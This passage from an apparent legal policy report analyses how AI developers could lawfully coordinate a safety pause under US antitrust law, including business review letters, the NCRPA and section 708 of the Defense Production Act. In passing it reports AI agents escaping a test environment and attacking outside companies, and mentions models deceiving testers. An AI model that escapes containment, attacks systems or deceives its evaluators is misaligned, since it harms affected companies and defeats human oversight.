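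The posts seem to fall short of that. Altman's one definite promise was that OpenAI "will do the same" as Anthropic on independent evaluators. This looks like an acceptance of an offer, but admitting evaluators does not limit anybody's output. Altman gave only an opinion on the pace of development, with no figure, date or condition. So the companies made a specific commitment only on something harmless to competition, and expressed no more than general support on pace, which is the subject that matters to the subscribers.

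The subscribers can cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that he knew a joint limit would be illegal. The companies can reply that he would presumably not have asked for permission to negotiate if they had already made a deal.

The companies' later conduct might strengthen the subscribers' case. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and the next day Altman told CNBC that the company was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model", according to AP. Anthropic's delay followed in November. A plaintiff could argue that the rivals each accepted a plan in public and then carried it out, much as the film distributors carried out a common plan in *Interstate Circuit*.

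But OpenAI had its own reasons to slow down. Its agents had attacked outside companies, and Altman had written on 12 September that pacing had already been a main topic of discussion inside OpenAI for weeks. The public evidence of an agreement therefore looks weak. Private messages between executives could change that, and the subscribers will probably be able to demand them if the case survives a motion to dismiss.

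An invitation that nobody accepted would be a matter for the FTC, because private plaintiffs cannot sue under the FTC Act. In 2006 the agency settled a case in which it had treated public remarks as an unlawful invitation. The chief executive of Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, had used a call with stock analysts to set out terms for ending a price war with the company's main rival. Amodei's appeal seems much less like a business offer, because he was also asking the government for permission and support.

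### What antitrust officials said about an exemption

Several present and former officials replied that safety work does not need an exemption, according to statements collected by Mondaq. Stanley Woodward, the Associate Attorney General and head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law could accommodate coordination on safety, and said that anyone at a frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security" was already lawful. The chairman of the FTC, Andrew Ferguson, was more hostile and said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out.

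Kanter and Amodei were talking about partly different kinds of coordination. Kanter meant joint work such as sharing information about threats, and he also said that AI firms "do not need to coordinate" to deliver safe products. Amodei wanted room to discuss limits on development, the kind of coordination antitrust officials are most likely to regard as a cartel. Kanter may well be right that genuine safety work needs no exemption, but that does not permit developers to pause jointly.

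Under Woodward's offer, a developer with a specific project in mind, such as a shared testing programme, could describe it to the department and find out whether the department objected. The department was also reportedly considering new guidance. But Mondaq warns that private plaintiffs may still sue companies over safety measures that regulators accept.

Developers had little reason to expect the law to change quickly. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law so they could collaborate. President Trump rejected the companies' calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy".

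### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. According to AP, the company signatories were Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Huang for Nvidia, and Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. A pause would suspend competition in frontier models among the companies other than Nvidia, which mainly sells chips.

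The companies made four commitments, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) sets out:

1. Internal controls to monitor models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and to prevent models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and to fix any problems.
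3. An independent external auditor to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from the internal team and the auditor.

None of these four commitments limits how fast a company can develop AI. AP notes that companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised to. Crowell & Moring point out that the federal government has tried this approach before, when President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023.

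Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no other binding force, and signatories face no stated penalty for breaking their promises. Trump said that he would appoint someone to oversee the Accord and suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", but without legal powers they could do little more than criticise a company in public. Each company's auditors report to its own board, so if a future pause depended on audits of this kind, a developer could not learn from them that a competitor had secretly resumed training.

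The Accord doesn't protect its signatories from antitrust law, because a president's signature cannot replace an exemption from Congress. It may add to their legal risk, because the companies promised to "meet regularly to establish standards". The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks this may raise antitrust concerns, given the suits already pending.

The antitrust risk of the meetings depends on what the companies discuss. A common method for checking that a model cannot escape its test environment would be fairly easy to defend. A standard that barred further training until a model passed certain tests would amount to the checkpoints in Amodei's second step, adopted without the waiver he had asked for. The meetings could also give the subscribers evidence of direct talks between rivals followed by a change in conduct, which their case now seems to lack.

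The signatories said that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Such a law would strengthen enforcement by making controls and audits compulsory, but it would not require a pause. On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI. Amodei, who was there, told reporters that AI carried "very real risks" and that the way to address them was "still under discussion".

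That discussion passed to a new body on 4 October, when Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who are to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Ferguson of the FTC; Emil Michael, the chief technology officer of the Department of War; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They are to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, and report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, which is the start of February 2027 if counted from the announcement. The announced task does not specifically include antitrust, but Ferguson, a sceptic of exemptions, will have a say in whatever the group recommends.

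## Agency guidance, review letters and the research-venture statute

A developer that accepted Woodward's offer of a meeting would probably end up in a procedure the Justice Department has run for decades, in which companies describe a plan before they carry it out and the department tells them whether it would sue. The FTC offers a similar one. Miller argues that frontier companies have more room for collective safety work under existing routes than the debate over a waiver suggests. This is probably true of shared testing and research, but much less true of an agreement to stop work.

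### Asking the agencies first

Under the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure*, companies must request a "business review letter" in writing, and only for conduct they have not yet begun. They must submit every operative document and a written account of any oral understandings. For a joint venture, the Department's *What Is A Business Review?* also lists market shares, the ten largest customers, any limits on the members' freedom to compete, and two years of business plans for the products concerned as information to submit.

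If applicants supply all this at the start, the department tries to answer within 60 to 90 days, though it calls this a target, not a deadline. It has moved faster in emergencies. Its page on *Business Reviews* lists expedited procedures for hurricanes and COVID-19, and during the pandemic the agencies aimed to answer within seven days. The department could presumably create a similar fast track for AI without new legislation. Developers could also submit the rules of a test-triggered pause in advance, so they would not have to wait for an answer after a model failed the test.

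In its letter, the department states only its intentions on that date, and it remains free to sue later. The letter covers only the companies that joined the request, so a developer that joined the pause later would need its own letter. Still, the department says it has never brought a criminal case over conduct it had said it did not intend to challenge, provided the applicants had disclosed everything. For executives who could face prison, that record may be the best reason to apply.

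The FTC's equivalent is the advisory opinion, which typically takes at least several months, according to the FTC's *Guidance From Staff of the Bureau of Competition's Health Care Division*. Staff are likely to ask why the plan could not work with a milder restraint. The FTC ordinarily declines questions that would require extensive investigation or testing. The safety case for a pause raises several such questions, including how dangerous a model is and whether a six-month pause would help. Staff may still be able to tell applicants whether a plan looks illegal per se, which is what developers considering a pause most need to know, though the answer may be unfavorable.

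Most opinions come from the staff. The commissioners do not formally approve these and may sue despite them. An opinion from the commissioners protects a company more, because the Commission promises not to proceed against the company for what it did in good faith reliance on the advice, as long as the company disclosed all the facts and stops when the Commission withdraws the opinion.

The agencies want a plan concrete enough to judge, but signing a pause contract may already be an offence, so developers would have to draft one and leave it unsigned until the agency replied. Under the FTC's guidance, competitors may do some preparation if they do not yet agree on matters each would otherwise decide alone, but talks about a pause would be almost entirely about those matters.

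As with other agency guidance, neither answer prevents a private or state lawsuit, because subscribers and state attorneys general do not get their right to sue from the agency.

A request for a review letter could even help a plaintiff. The Justice Department publishes the request with its reply and normally releases the supporting documents within thirty days, unless the applicant shows good cause to withhold them. The subscribers suing the four AI companies have little public evidence of an agreement, but the file would provide it if the companies obtained a letter and then went ahead with a pause.

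### The research-venture statute

Congress has given joint research firmer protection. The *National Cooperative Research Act* of 1984 covered research ventures. Congress extended it to joint production in 1993, renaming it the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act* (NCRPA), and to standards bodies in 2004.

The NCRPA requires courts to judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, whether or not its members have notified anyone. When a court defines the market, it must consider worldwide capacity where appropriate, according to the text on the government's govinfo site. That could help American developers, who could point to Chinese rivals outside the venture. But the court weighs effects on competition, so the NCRPA does not solve the problem the engineers' association faced when it cited public safety in its defense.

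If members also want lower damages, one of them must file a notice with the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement. The notice names the parties and describes the venture's nature and objectives. The agencies have 30 days to publish a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. The venture needs no approval, and the protection begins on publication or when the 30 days run out.

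From then on, Title 15 of the *United States Code* limits a plaintiff who sues over conduct within the notified scope to the actual loss, plus interest and the costs of the suit. The same limit applies to claims under state antitrust law, which an agency letter cannot affect. The limit does not prevent an injunction or a criminal case.

Suppose customers prove that a joint venture between two developers cost them $1 billion. Assume the case takes three years and the interest rate is 4%.

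| | Venture not notified | Venture notified |
|---|---|---|
| Proven loss | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Multiplier | 3 | 1 |
| Interest before judgment | Usually none | About $125 million |
| Total, before legal fees | $3 billion | About $1.125 billion |

If the developers thought they had a 10% chance of losing, notification would cut the expected cost from $300 million to about $113 million. *L* in the payoff table at the start of the report would therefore fall by more than half, but not to zero.

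The saving applies only to conduct the NCRPA covers, and the Act excludes most of what makes up a pause. *Public Law 103-42* (1993) excludes any agreement "restricting, requiring, or otherwise involving the production" of a product outside the venture. A separate exclusion covers limits on marketing and distribution, which would probably include a joint hold on releasing models.

Developers might argue that training is research, not production. However, the NCRPA also excludes from its protection any limits on members' other research, unless the limits are reasonably required to prevent misuse of the venture's results or of proprietary information that a member contributed. This exception might protect a rule against building on a dangerous technique that another member reported in confidence, but it would not protect a general halt to training. If such a halt caused the $1 billion loss,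 the plaintiffs could again ask for $3 billion.

Exclusion from the NCRPA does not make an agreement illegal. A shared laboratory's short hold on release could still be lawful as an ancillary restraint, but the parties would risk triple damages. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* accordingly describes the protection of the NCRPA and similar statutes as only partial.

### Sharing threats

Cybersecurity is the closest precedent for safety cooperation between rivals. In 2014 the agencies found that some companies were reluctant to share threat information because lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. They responded with a joint policy statement that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The statement covered attack signatures and similar technical material, but not competitors' prices, output or strategic plans.

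The statement did not remove enough of the uncertainty, and 20 months later Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the Act, private companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange threat indicators or defensive measures, or help one another against a threat, for cybersecurity purposes. Unlike the 2014 statement, this exemption binds courts. But the Act does not permit price fixing or exchanges of information about "future competitive planning", which would presumably include a developer's schedule for training and releasing models.

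Lawyers disagree about how much AI safety work the 2015 law covers. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees some merit in the argument that the present wording could cover relevant research shared between laboratories. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, written by advocates of a new exemption, argues that the law does not cover the current set of risks. Coverage probably depends on the risk, since an attempt to steal a model looks like an ordinary cyber threat, while a model that deceives its testers does not.

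The Just Security article also cites testimony showing that companies remain cautious. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, testified about distillation, in which a company trains a model on the outputs of a rival's. He said that because of antitrust concerns, the Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. Meserole represents companies that want more legal protection, so his testimony is not neutral, but he was describing discussions they had not held.

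The 2015 law has also become unreliable. It was due to expire on 30 September 2025, and Congress has let it lapse twice since then (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The latest extension, part of a stopgap funding bill, runs only to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

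The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the law through 2035, and 35 business associations have urged Congress to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senate committee chairman Rand Paul insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech. An exemption for a pause could run into similar disputes. If it lapsed during the pause, companies that kept pausing together could face lawsuits again.

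### The missing guidelines

The agencies also issued general guidance in 2000, the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, but withdrew it in December 2024, saying it relied on outdated policy statements and no longer reflected the case law. Ferguson, then a commissioner and not yet chair of the FTC, voted against the withdrawal, so his hostility to an exemption does not necessarily extend to guidance.

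The old guidelines would not have protected a pause. Their main safety zone covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market, and the leading developers would almost certainly exceed that share. It also excluded agreements that were illegal per se.

On 23 February 2026 the agencies opened a joint inquiry into whether to issue new guidance, and they took comments until 24 April. Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, submitted *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (Abbott, 2026), which asked the agencies to declare that they would ordinarily not challenge research ventures, safety standards or certain technical exchanges. He also asked them to keep "naked agreements on price, output, wages, or customer allocation" outside these safe harbours. His proposal would therefore not protect a bare agreement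 to pause, even though he thinks antitrust law deters too much cooperation.

The inquiry does not appear to have produced new guidelines yet. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). They had issued no guidance on AI security when the Just Security article appeared later in the summer.

### What antitrust experts want

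In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published a survey of antitrust experts on an AI slowdown. It quotes seven unattributed answers, which show a range of opinion but not how common each view is in the profession.

Two of the seven saw no need for an exemption or guidance. One of them wanted the government to regulate AI in advance, because major developers had "already proven" that protecting society was not their incentive. The other thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under existing law. Two of the larger group that preferred guidance mentioned business review letters. One asked for "prompt (!)" replies, and the other doubted that today's agencies would handle the letters well. Only one respondent was open to an exemption, and thought that explicit coordination needed either an exemption or guidance to avoid "a slippery slope".

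### Which parts of a pause these tools can cover

| Activity | Best existing protection | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Warning rivals of a cyberattack | The 2015 law, while it is in force | Exchanges about future plans |
| Sharing other safety test results | Agency guidance or a letter | Private and state suits |
| Joint safety research | The NCRPA, with notification | Actual damages and injunctions |
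| Writing common safety standards | The NCRPA, for the standards body | Triple damages for the companies |
| Agreeing to delay training or release | A letter, if an agency would give one | Private and state suits, with triple damages |

The NCRPA limits the damages a standards body has to pay, but its definition of such a body, as published on govinfo, does not include the companies that take part in the body's work. To qualify, the body must follow open and balanced procedures, with a right of appeal. The regular meetings that six companies promised in the White House Accord would not qualify unless the companies adopted such rules.

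Joint research also has to fit the form the NCRPA requires. Engineers who find a flaw during an experiment may want to call a rival company immediately, before anyone has signed a contract or filed a notice. Agency guidance suits such calls better because companies can consult it in advance, though it offers weaker protection in a lawsuit.

Agreements on timing and output are harder because competitors are supposed to decide these independently. Two developers can compare test results, adopt the same test and share a laboratory while each still chooses when to train and release its next model, but in a pause they give up that choice.

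Felstead proposes to close part of the gap by amending the NCRPA. The change would permit limits on output that demonstrably reduce a risk, such as a newly found dangerous capability, through a transparent process with a time limit and a right of review. This would protect a test-triggered pause better than an open-ended one. The act would still cap damages but would not require anyone to keep the pause. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which can defeat an antitrust claim altogether, is the strongest protection in existing federal law that a pause might use.

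## Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, step by step

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to help President Truman mobilise industry for the Korean War. Section 708 lets competing companies work together on national defence under an agreement that the government has sponsored and approved. According to *A Novel Antitrust Defense for COVID-19 Agreements* (Toto, Sigillito and Gidley, 2020), the original text gave companies immunity for anything they did at the President's request under such an agreement. In 1975 Congress replaced the immunity with a defence that companies had to prove in court. They also had to prove good faith until Congress dropped that requirement in 1991.

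Participants cooperate under two kinds of document, each of which needs its own approval. A voluntary agreement sets out the purpose and the participants, and a plan of action sets out the methods they will use.

### From a presidential finding to an approved agreement

The procedure comes from section 708, published on govinfo, and from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Voluntary Agreements Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950* (1981).

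1. **Finding.** The President finds that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense" or to its preparedness programmes.
2. **Delegation.** The President can hand the work to an official whom the Senate has confirmed, known as the sponsor. The sponsor must consult the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before consulting industry, and needs the Attorney General's permission to start.
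3. **Rules.** The sponsor follows FEMA's rules or writes its own, which it must publish at least 30 days before they take effect.
4. **Proposal.** The sponsor sends the Attorney General and FEMA a document that states the agreement's purpose, the facts behind the finding and the proposed participants.
5. **Meetings.** If the Attorney General approves the proposal, the sponsor calls meetings to draft the agreement, announces each one at least seven days ahead, and chairs it. Officials from the Justice Department and the FTC must attend. The sponsor has a verbatim transcript made, and the public may attend unless the discussion would reveal classified information, trade secrets or similar material.
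6. **Approval.** The sponsor certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chairman, must also find that its purpose "may not reasonably be achieved" by an agreement less harmful to competition, or with no agreement at all. The Attorney General publishes this finding in the *Federal Register*, and the sponsor sends Congress a copy of the agreement.
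7. **Plan of action.** Participants adopt a detailed plan, which needs the same certification and finding before it takes effect.

The fixed waiting periods total only 17 days if the sponsor uses FEMA's rules, but the Attorney General has no deadline for any of the approvals. Preparation can take much longer. In June 2026 President Trump made a finding about shortages in munitions production and delegated the work to the Pentagon. The official in charge had been working towards an agreement since about September, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. The munitions companies had therefore reached only the second step after about nine months, which is longer than the half-year in Amodei's warning.

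The law has a faster track for emergencies. After an event that "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure", the President can personally determine that a specific agreement is necessary. The sponsor may then skip the early consultation with the Attorney General and the FTC and publish the rules afterwards. The Attorney General must still make the final finding. This track could help developers pause after a disastrous AI attack, but not before one.

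### Supervision after approval

The sponsor must call or approve in advance every meeting to carry out the agreement, and a federal employee must be present. Participants must keep all related records for five years, including messages to one another and to other companies in the industry. Officials may inspect these records. The Attorney General and the FTC's chairman monitor whether participants are following the terms and whether competition is being harmed. The Attorney General and the sponsor each report to Congress at least once a year.

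An agreement expires after five years unless the sponsor and the Attorney General renew their findings. Either of them can change or end it sooner, and the protection stops for anything companies do afterwards. A participant can leave at any time by giving the sponsor written notice.

This is much closer to the monitoring a pause needs than anything in the NCRPA or a review letter. However, the inspection power covers documents, and a developer could hide a training run by keeping it out of them. A plan of action for a pause would therefore also need technical checks.

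### What the defence protects

Section 708 provides a defence to civil and criminal cases under federal antitrust law and "any similar law of any State". It therefore works against state attorneys general and private plaintiffs as well as the federal agencies. To use the defence for a pause, a developer would have to prove each of the following:

1. The President, or an official acting for him, initiated the agreement, and the government approved it as section 708 requires.
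2. The agreement or its plan of action specified the developer's conduct, or at least covered it.
3. The developer complied with section 708 and its rules, and with the terms of the agreement.
4. The President or his designee authorised the agreement and "actively supervised" it.

Suppose three developers stop training for 60 days under an approved plan, and their executives also agree over dinner not to cut subscription prices. The defence covers the pause but not the agreement on prices. It might also not cover any decision about the pause that the executives made at the dinner, because no federal employee was there.

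A plaintiff can still defeat the defence by showing that a company acted "for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws". A subscriber might argue that any agreement to limit output has that purpose, but the defence would then protect almost nothing, because companies need it only for conduct that antitrust law might forbid. Toto and colleagues suggest that the exception covers only actions that fall outside the approved agreement and whose sole purpose is to break antitrust law. They also warn that plaintiffs might recast an antitrust claim as a state consumer protection claim, which the defence arguably doesn't cover. They think it should, because such claims would otherwise defeat the purpose of the section.

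The defence also covers talks held to develop an agreement, even before it is approved. This is the nearest thing in existing law to the "narrow waiver" for safety conversations that Amodei requested. It would protect developers who discussed a training cap in the sponsor's meetings, but probably not executives who worked out the terms among themselves before the government started the process. The law-firm primer on Mondaq advises companies not to coordinate in reliance on section 708 until an agreement that covers them has been approved.

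The primer adds that no published court decision interprets the protection, so nobody knows how strictly a judge would apply these conditions. There are also no reports of an Attorney General rejecting a proposed agreement. This doesn't prove that approval is easy, because agencies tend to settle the terms with the Justice Department before asking for a final decision.

### Contracts with outsiders

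A pause could make developers breach contracts with their customers. Suppose a developer has agreed to deliver a new model to a bank by March, and an approved pause delays it until June. If the bank sues, section 708 gives the developer a separate defence, provided that the breach was "caused predominantly" by action taken "during an emergency" to carry out the pause agreement. The developer must still do what it can to limit the bank's loss, perhaps by supplying its older model on better terms.

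Section 708 does not define "emergency", so a developer might have to prove that one existed. That could require showing more than the threat the President found at the start. A signatory that secretly resumed training could not use this defence against its partners, because breaking a pause is not carrying it out.

### How long the law will last

Section 708 does not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), but most of the Act's other provisions do unless Congress renews them. Those provisions lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, and Congress then extended them to 30 September 2026.

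The Act appears to have been extended again, but only until 11 December, the date given in a draft of the latest stopgap funding law published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). A pending bill would extend the Act by five years and make other changes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

A lapse would still affect a pause agreement. Section 708 would remain in force, but the Act's definition of national defence, on which the section's first step depends, would expire. A court would then have to decide what Congress meant by the term, and a company defending a pause could not be sure the court would read it as broadly as the Act defines it today.

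### Whether AI threatens national defence

The Act's current definition of national defense includes military production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) criticises presidents of both parties for using the Act under "an ever-expanding definition of national defense". If he is right, a President could easily fit AI into the definition.

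AI-enabled attacks fit easily, as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests. The government was already treating the cyber abilities of AI models as a national security matter. In June, Trump signed an executive order on AI prompted by the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank.

Loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction altogether, is harder to fit under section 708. Supporters can point out that the section requires only conditions that "may" pose a direct threat, and that the July agents had already escaped a test environment. Opponents can reply that a danger is not "direct" if it depends on abilities future models might not have, and that the July attack did no known damage to a defence programme.

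A President who considers frontier models essential to the military might also see the pause itself as the threat. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act's compulsory powers to obtain Anthropic's technology on the Pentagon's terms, as Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*.

Courts usually defer to presidents on national security, so a finding based on cyberattacks would probably survive a challenge. But that finding would support only a pause that addressed cyberattacks. A general halt to AI research would need a broader finding, based on more speculative evidence.

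### An agreement to produce less

The title of section 708 refers to "preparedness programs and expansion of production capacity and supply". A pause would reduce the supply of new models, at least for a time, so opponents can argue that the section was written for the opposite purpose. The FTC describes section 708 agreements as aimed at "production and distribution problems" that impair preparedness. FEMA's rules also refer to "expanding productive capacity and supply", and they void any term of an agreement that is inconsistent with them. A plaintiff could argue that a limit on training is such a term.

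The main argument on the other side comes from the section's text. In 2009, Congress deleted a reference to expanding capacity and supply "beyond levels needed to meet essential civilian demand" from the purpose clause in subsection (c)(1), and agreements now need only "help provide for the national defense". The Supreme Court has long held that a title cannot limit the plain meaning of the text below it. FEMA's rules date from 1981 and still follow the wording that Congress removed.

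Early practice under the Act also suggests that section 708 could cover agreements to supply less of something. In 1952 Congress barred the approval of further voluntary agreements on credit control, under which lenders had agreed to restrain their lending. It would hardly have needed the ban if section 708 had never allowed such agreements. This is limited evidence, because the agreements rested on the broader original text and Congress chose to end them.

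Judges also read antitrust exemptions narrowly. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authority from Congress before an agency could make a decision of vast economic significance, and a halt to frontier AI might well count as such a decision. The companies could reply that the government would be approving their voluntary agreement, not regulating them.

The text seems to favour the companies, but they would bear the risk of a court disagreeing. The defence requires approval "in accordance with this section", so a judge who thought section 708 didn't allow output limits could deny the defence for a pause that had already taken place. Section 707 of the Act protects companies that obey a rule, regulation or order that a court later finds invalid, but a voluntary agreement is not obviously any of those.

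A sponsor could reduce the risk in two ways. It could write its own rules without the old language about supply, though the Energy Department kept much the same phrase in its rules for nuclear fuel companies, *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2025). The sponsor could also make the pause part of an agreement that expands something, such as the country's capacity to test models and defend its networks.

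### The finding of necessity

The Attorney General must find that no less restrictive arrangement would work. The companies would argue that they face a prisoner's dilemma that independent evaluators alone would not solve.

Opponents could cite Woodward's view that existing law could allow coordination on safety, which would matter because his division would probably advise the Attorney General. The Attorney General would then have to explain why sharing warnings and test results was not enough.

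The explanation would be easiest for a short pause limited to models with a demonstrated ability to attack networks. It would be harder for a fixed cap on computing power, which would also stop models that might have passed every test. A general halt until a certain date looks hardest to justify, because the Attorney General would have to rule out every version with a trigger or an earlier end date. Each of these pauses would also have to achieve its purpose even if some capable developers had not joined.

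### Who would have to start it

The defence covers only agreements "initiated by the President", so companies cannot start the process by signing an agreement and sending it in for approval, as they can with a business review letter. They can still ask him to act, and Mondaq's primer recommends approaching potential sponsors early, directly or through trade associations.

The request would not have to go to Trump, because a 2012 executive order delegated the power to consult industry under section 708 to the heads of several agencies. A cabinet secretary might therefore be able to begin without a new presidential order. The Commerce Department seems a natural sponsor, because its Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests frontier models for national security risks. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reports that the companies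 agreed to share models with the centre for this testing, but that officials do not block releases.

In practice, no secretary is likely to sponsor a pause against the President's wishes, and Trump has promised never to stifle the growth of AI. The Attorney General must consult the FTC's chairman, Ferguson, before approving the proposal and again before making the finding, but Ferguson cannot veto an agreement. The White House could change its mind after a serious attack, or after the Super Intelligence Force reports early in 2027. Until then, White House opposition is the largest obstacle to using section 708, and better legal drafting would not remove it.

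### What an AI agreement might contain

Felstead reports that Anthropic has said a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Section 708 leaves these questions to the people who draft the documents. In the sketch below, I assume that the Commerce Secretary is the sponsor and the threat is AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure. The numbers are only illustrative.

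| | Voluntary agreement | First plan of action |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protect critical infrastructure from AI systems that can attack networks unaided | Contain the first models that can do so reliably |
| Participants | American frontier developers, with membership open to others that reach the frontier | The same developers, with the Commerce Department's AI centre as evaluator |
| Joint work | Build shared testing facilities and defensive tools | Run the same simulated attacks on every participant's new models |
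| Trigger | The sponsor decides when a pause starts, on the evaluator's advice | A model completes a full simulated attack in more than 10% of attempts |
| What stops | Only the work that a plan of action names | Release of that model, and all training runs likely to produce similar abilities |
| End | The sponsor decides, with a time limit in every plan | The evaluator accepts the safeguards, or 90 days pass without a written extension |
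| Verification | Officials may inspect records | Developers give the evaluator logs of their computing use |
| Forbidden subjects | Prices, customers, wages and existing products | Release plans for the period after the pause |

The sponsor, not the developers, would start and end each pause. This would help the companies prove active supervision and keep rivals from bargaining over one another's timetables. The sponsor would also notify the other participants when a model failed, so the developer would not have to message its competitors about stopping work.

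The computing logs could show rivals how a developer trains its models. Under FEMA's rules, though, a single participant may meet the sponsor solely to hand over information, and the usual requirements for public meetings don't apply as long as copies go promptly to the Attorney General, the FTC and FEMA. Officials can also withhold trade secrets from the public. The evaluator could therefore check the logs and tell the developers only whether each had stopped.

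The sponsor would need approval for the plan before any model reached the threshold. Otherwise, developers who learned that a model was dangerous would have to wait for meetings, certifications and findings before they could stop together without antitrust risk. With an approved plan, the sponsor could start the pause on the day the evaluator reported the result.

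## What section 708 agreements have been used for

Companies have mostly used section 708 to make or deliver more of something, such as bombers, fuel or protective equipment. The clearest exception, and the nearest precedent for a pause, is a 1951 agreement under which lenders tried to lend less.

### Immunity during the Korean War

The 1950 Act gave companies antitrust immunity for what they did within a voluntary agreement, as long as the President found that the agreement served the public interest by contributing to national defence. The Attorney General had to approve each agreement, but Congress gave him no test for weighing defence against competition. According to Analytic Sciences' *Options and Cost of Improving Industrial Responsiveness* (1985), a study for FEMA, the Justice Department checked only that an agreement's terms harmed competition as little as possible, and did not question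 whether the country needed the agreement.

By October 1951 the government had approved 24 agreements and was considering six more. Toto and colleagues count 30 in the first year, perhaps because they include those six. The total for the Korean War period reached 77.

Many of these agreements let arms makers share technical knowledge. When the Air Force wanted B-47 bombers faster than Boeing could build them, it hired Douglas and Lockheed to build them too. Each company sent a representative to adjoining offices in Wichita, Kansas, where they exchanged designs and solved production problems together. An Air Force colonel chaired their committee, and its decisions bound all three companies if he agreed.

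A few agreements dealt with the wider economy. One aimed to stabilise steel prices, and another had Boston newspapers save newsprint, which may have meant printing thinner papers.

### The agreement to lend less

In late 1950 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, wanted to slow inflation and direct credit to defence work. A single bank that refused a loan would achieve little, because the customer could go to another bank. A frontier AI developer that paused alone would face a similar problem.

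Bankers, insurers and Federal Reserve officials met in New York on 19 December 1950 to discuss a joint programme. The Attorney General approved it on 9 March 1951, 80 days later, and the Federal Reserve invited some 90,000 lenders to take part, according to Powell (1951), the Federal Reserve governor who chaired the programme's national committee.

The committee published a list of proper purposes for loans, which included defence production, farm goods and the higher cost of essential production. It discouraged loans for speculation or for buying out a company's shareholders. Lenders could ask one of 43 regional committees about a particular loan, but the committees could not enforce their advice.

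Powell told Congress in 1952 that individual banks had refused or postponed loans worth $7 million, $10 million and $27 million. New loans to metal manufacturers and utilities rose in the second half of 1951, while new loans to shops and commodity dealers fell. Analytic Sciences concluded that the programme had probably worked. But other credit controls were in force at the same time, and much of the evidence came from the people who ran the programme.

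Members of Congress complained that the government controlled consumer and home loans by law but let business lenders regulate themselves. The Federal Reserve suspended the programme in May 1952, after 14 months, and Congress banned such agreements the following month.

Congress lifted the ban in 1969 because a Senate committee wanted to allow voluntary credit controls again. This supports the view that section 708 can cover an agreement to supply less, although Congress rewrote the section in 1975.

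The lenders gave up much less than AI developers would in a pause. They could replace a speculative borrower with a defence contractor and keep lending, while a developer would have to stop the work it most depends on to stay competitive. Many banks also had a reason to please the Federal Reserve, which supervised them.

### Oil and tankers

In April 1951 workers went on strike at the Abadan refinery in Iran, the largest single source of aviation fuel outside the United States, and Iran soon nationalised its oil industry. The Attorney General approved an agreement among oil companies on 25 June and a plan of action on 2 August. The companies pooled tankers, exchanged supplies, raised production elsewhere and moved 33 million barrels into Europe.

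The Attorney General had objected to letting an industry representative chair the committee, but gave way because of the emergency. When the companies wanted a new agreement in 1953, the Justice Department insisted that an official attend every meeting and that the government approve the agenda.

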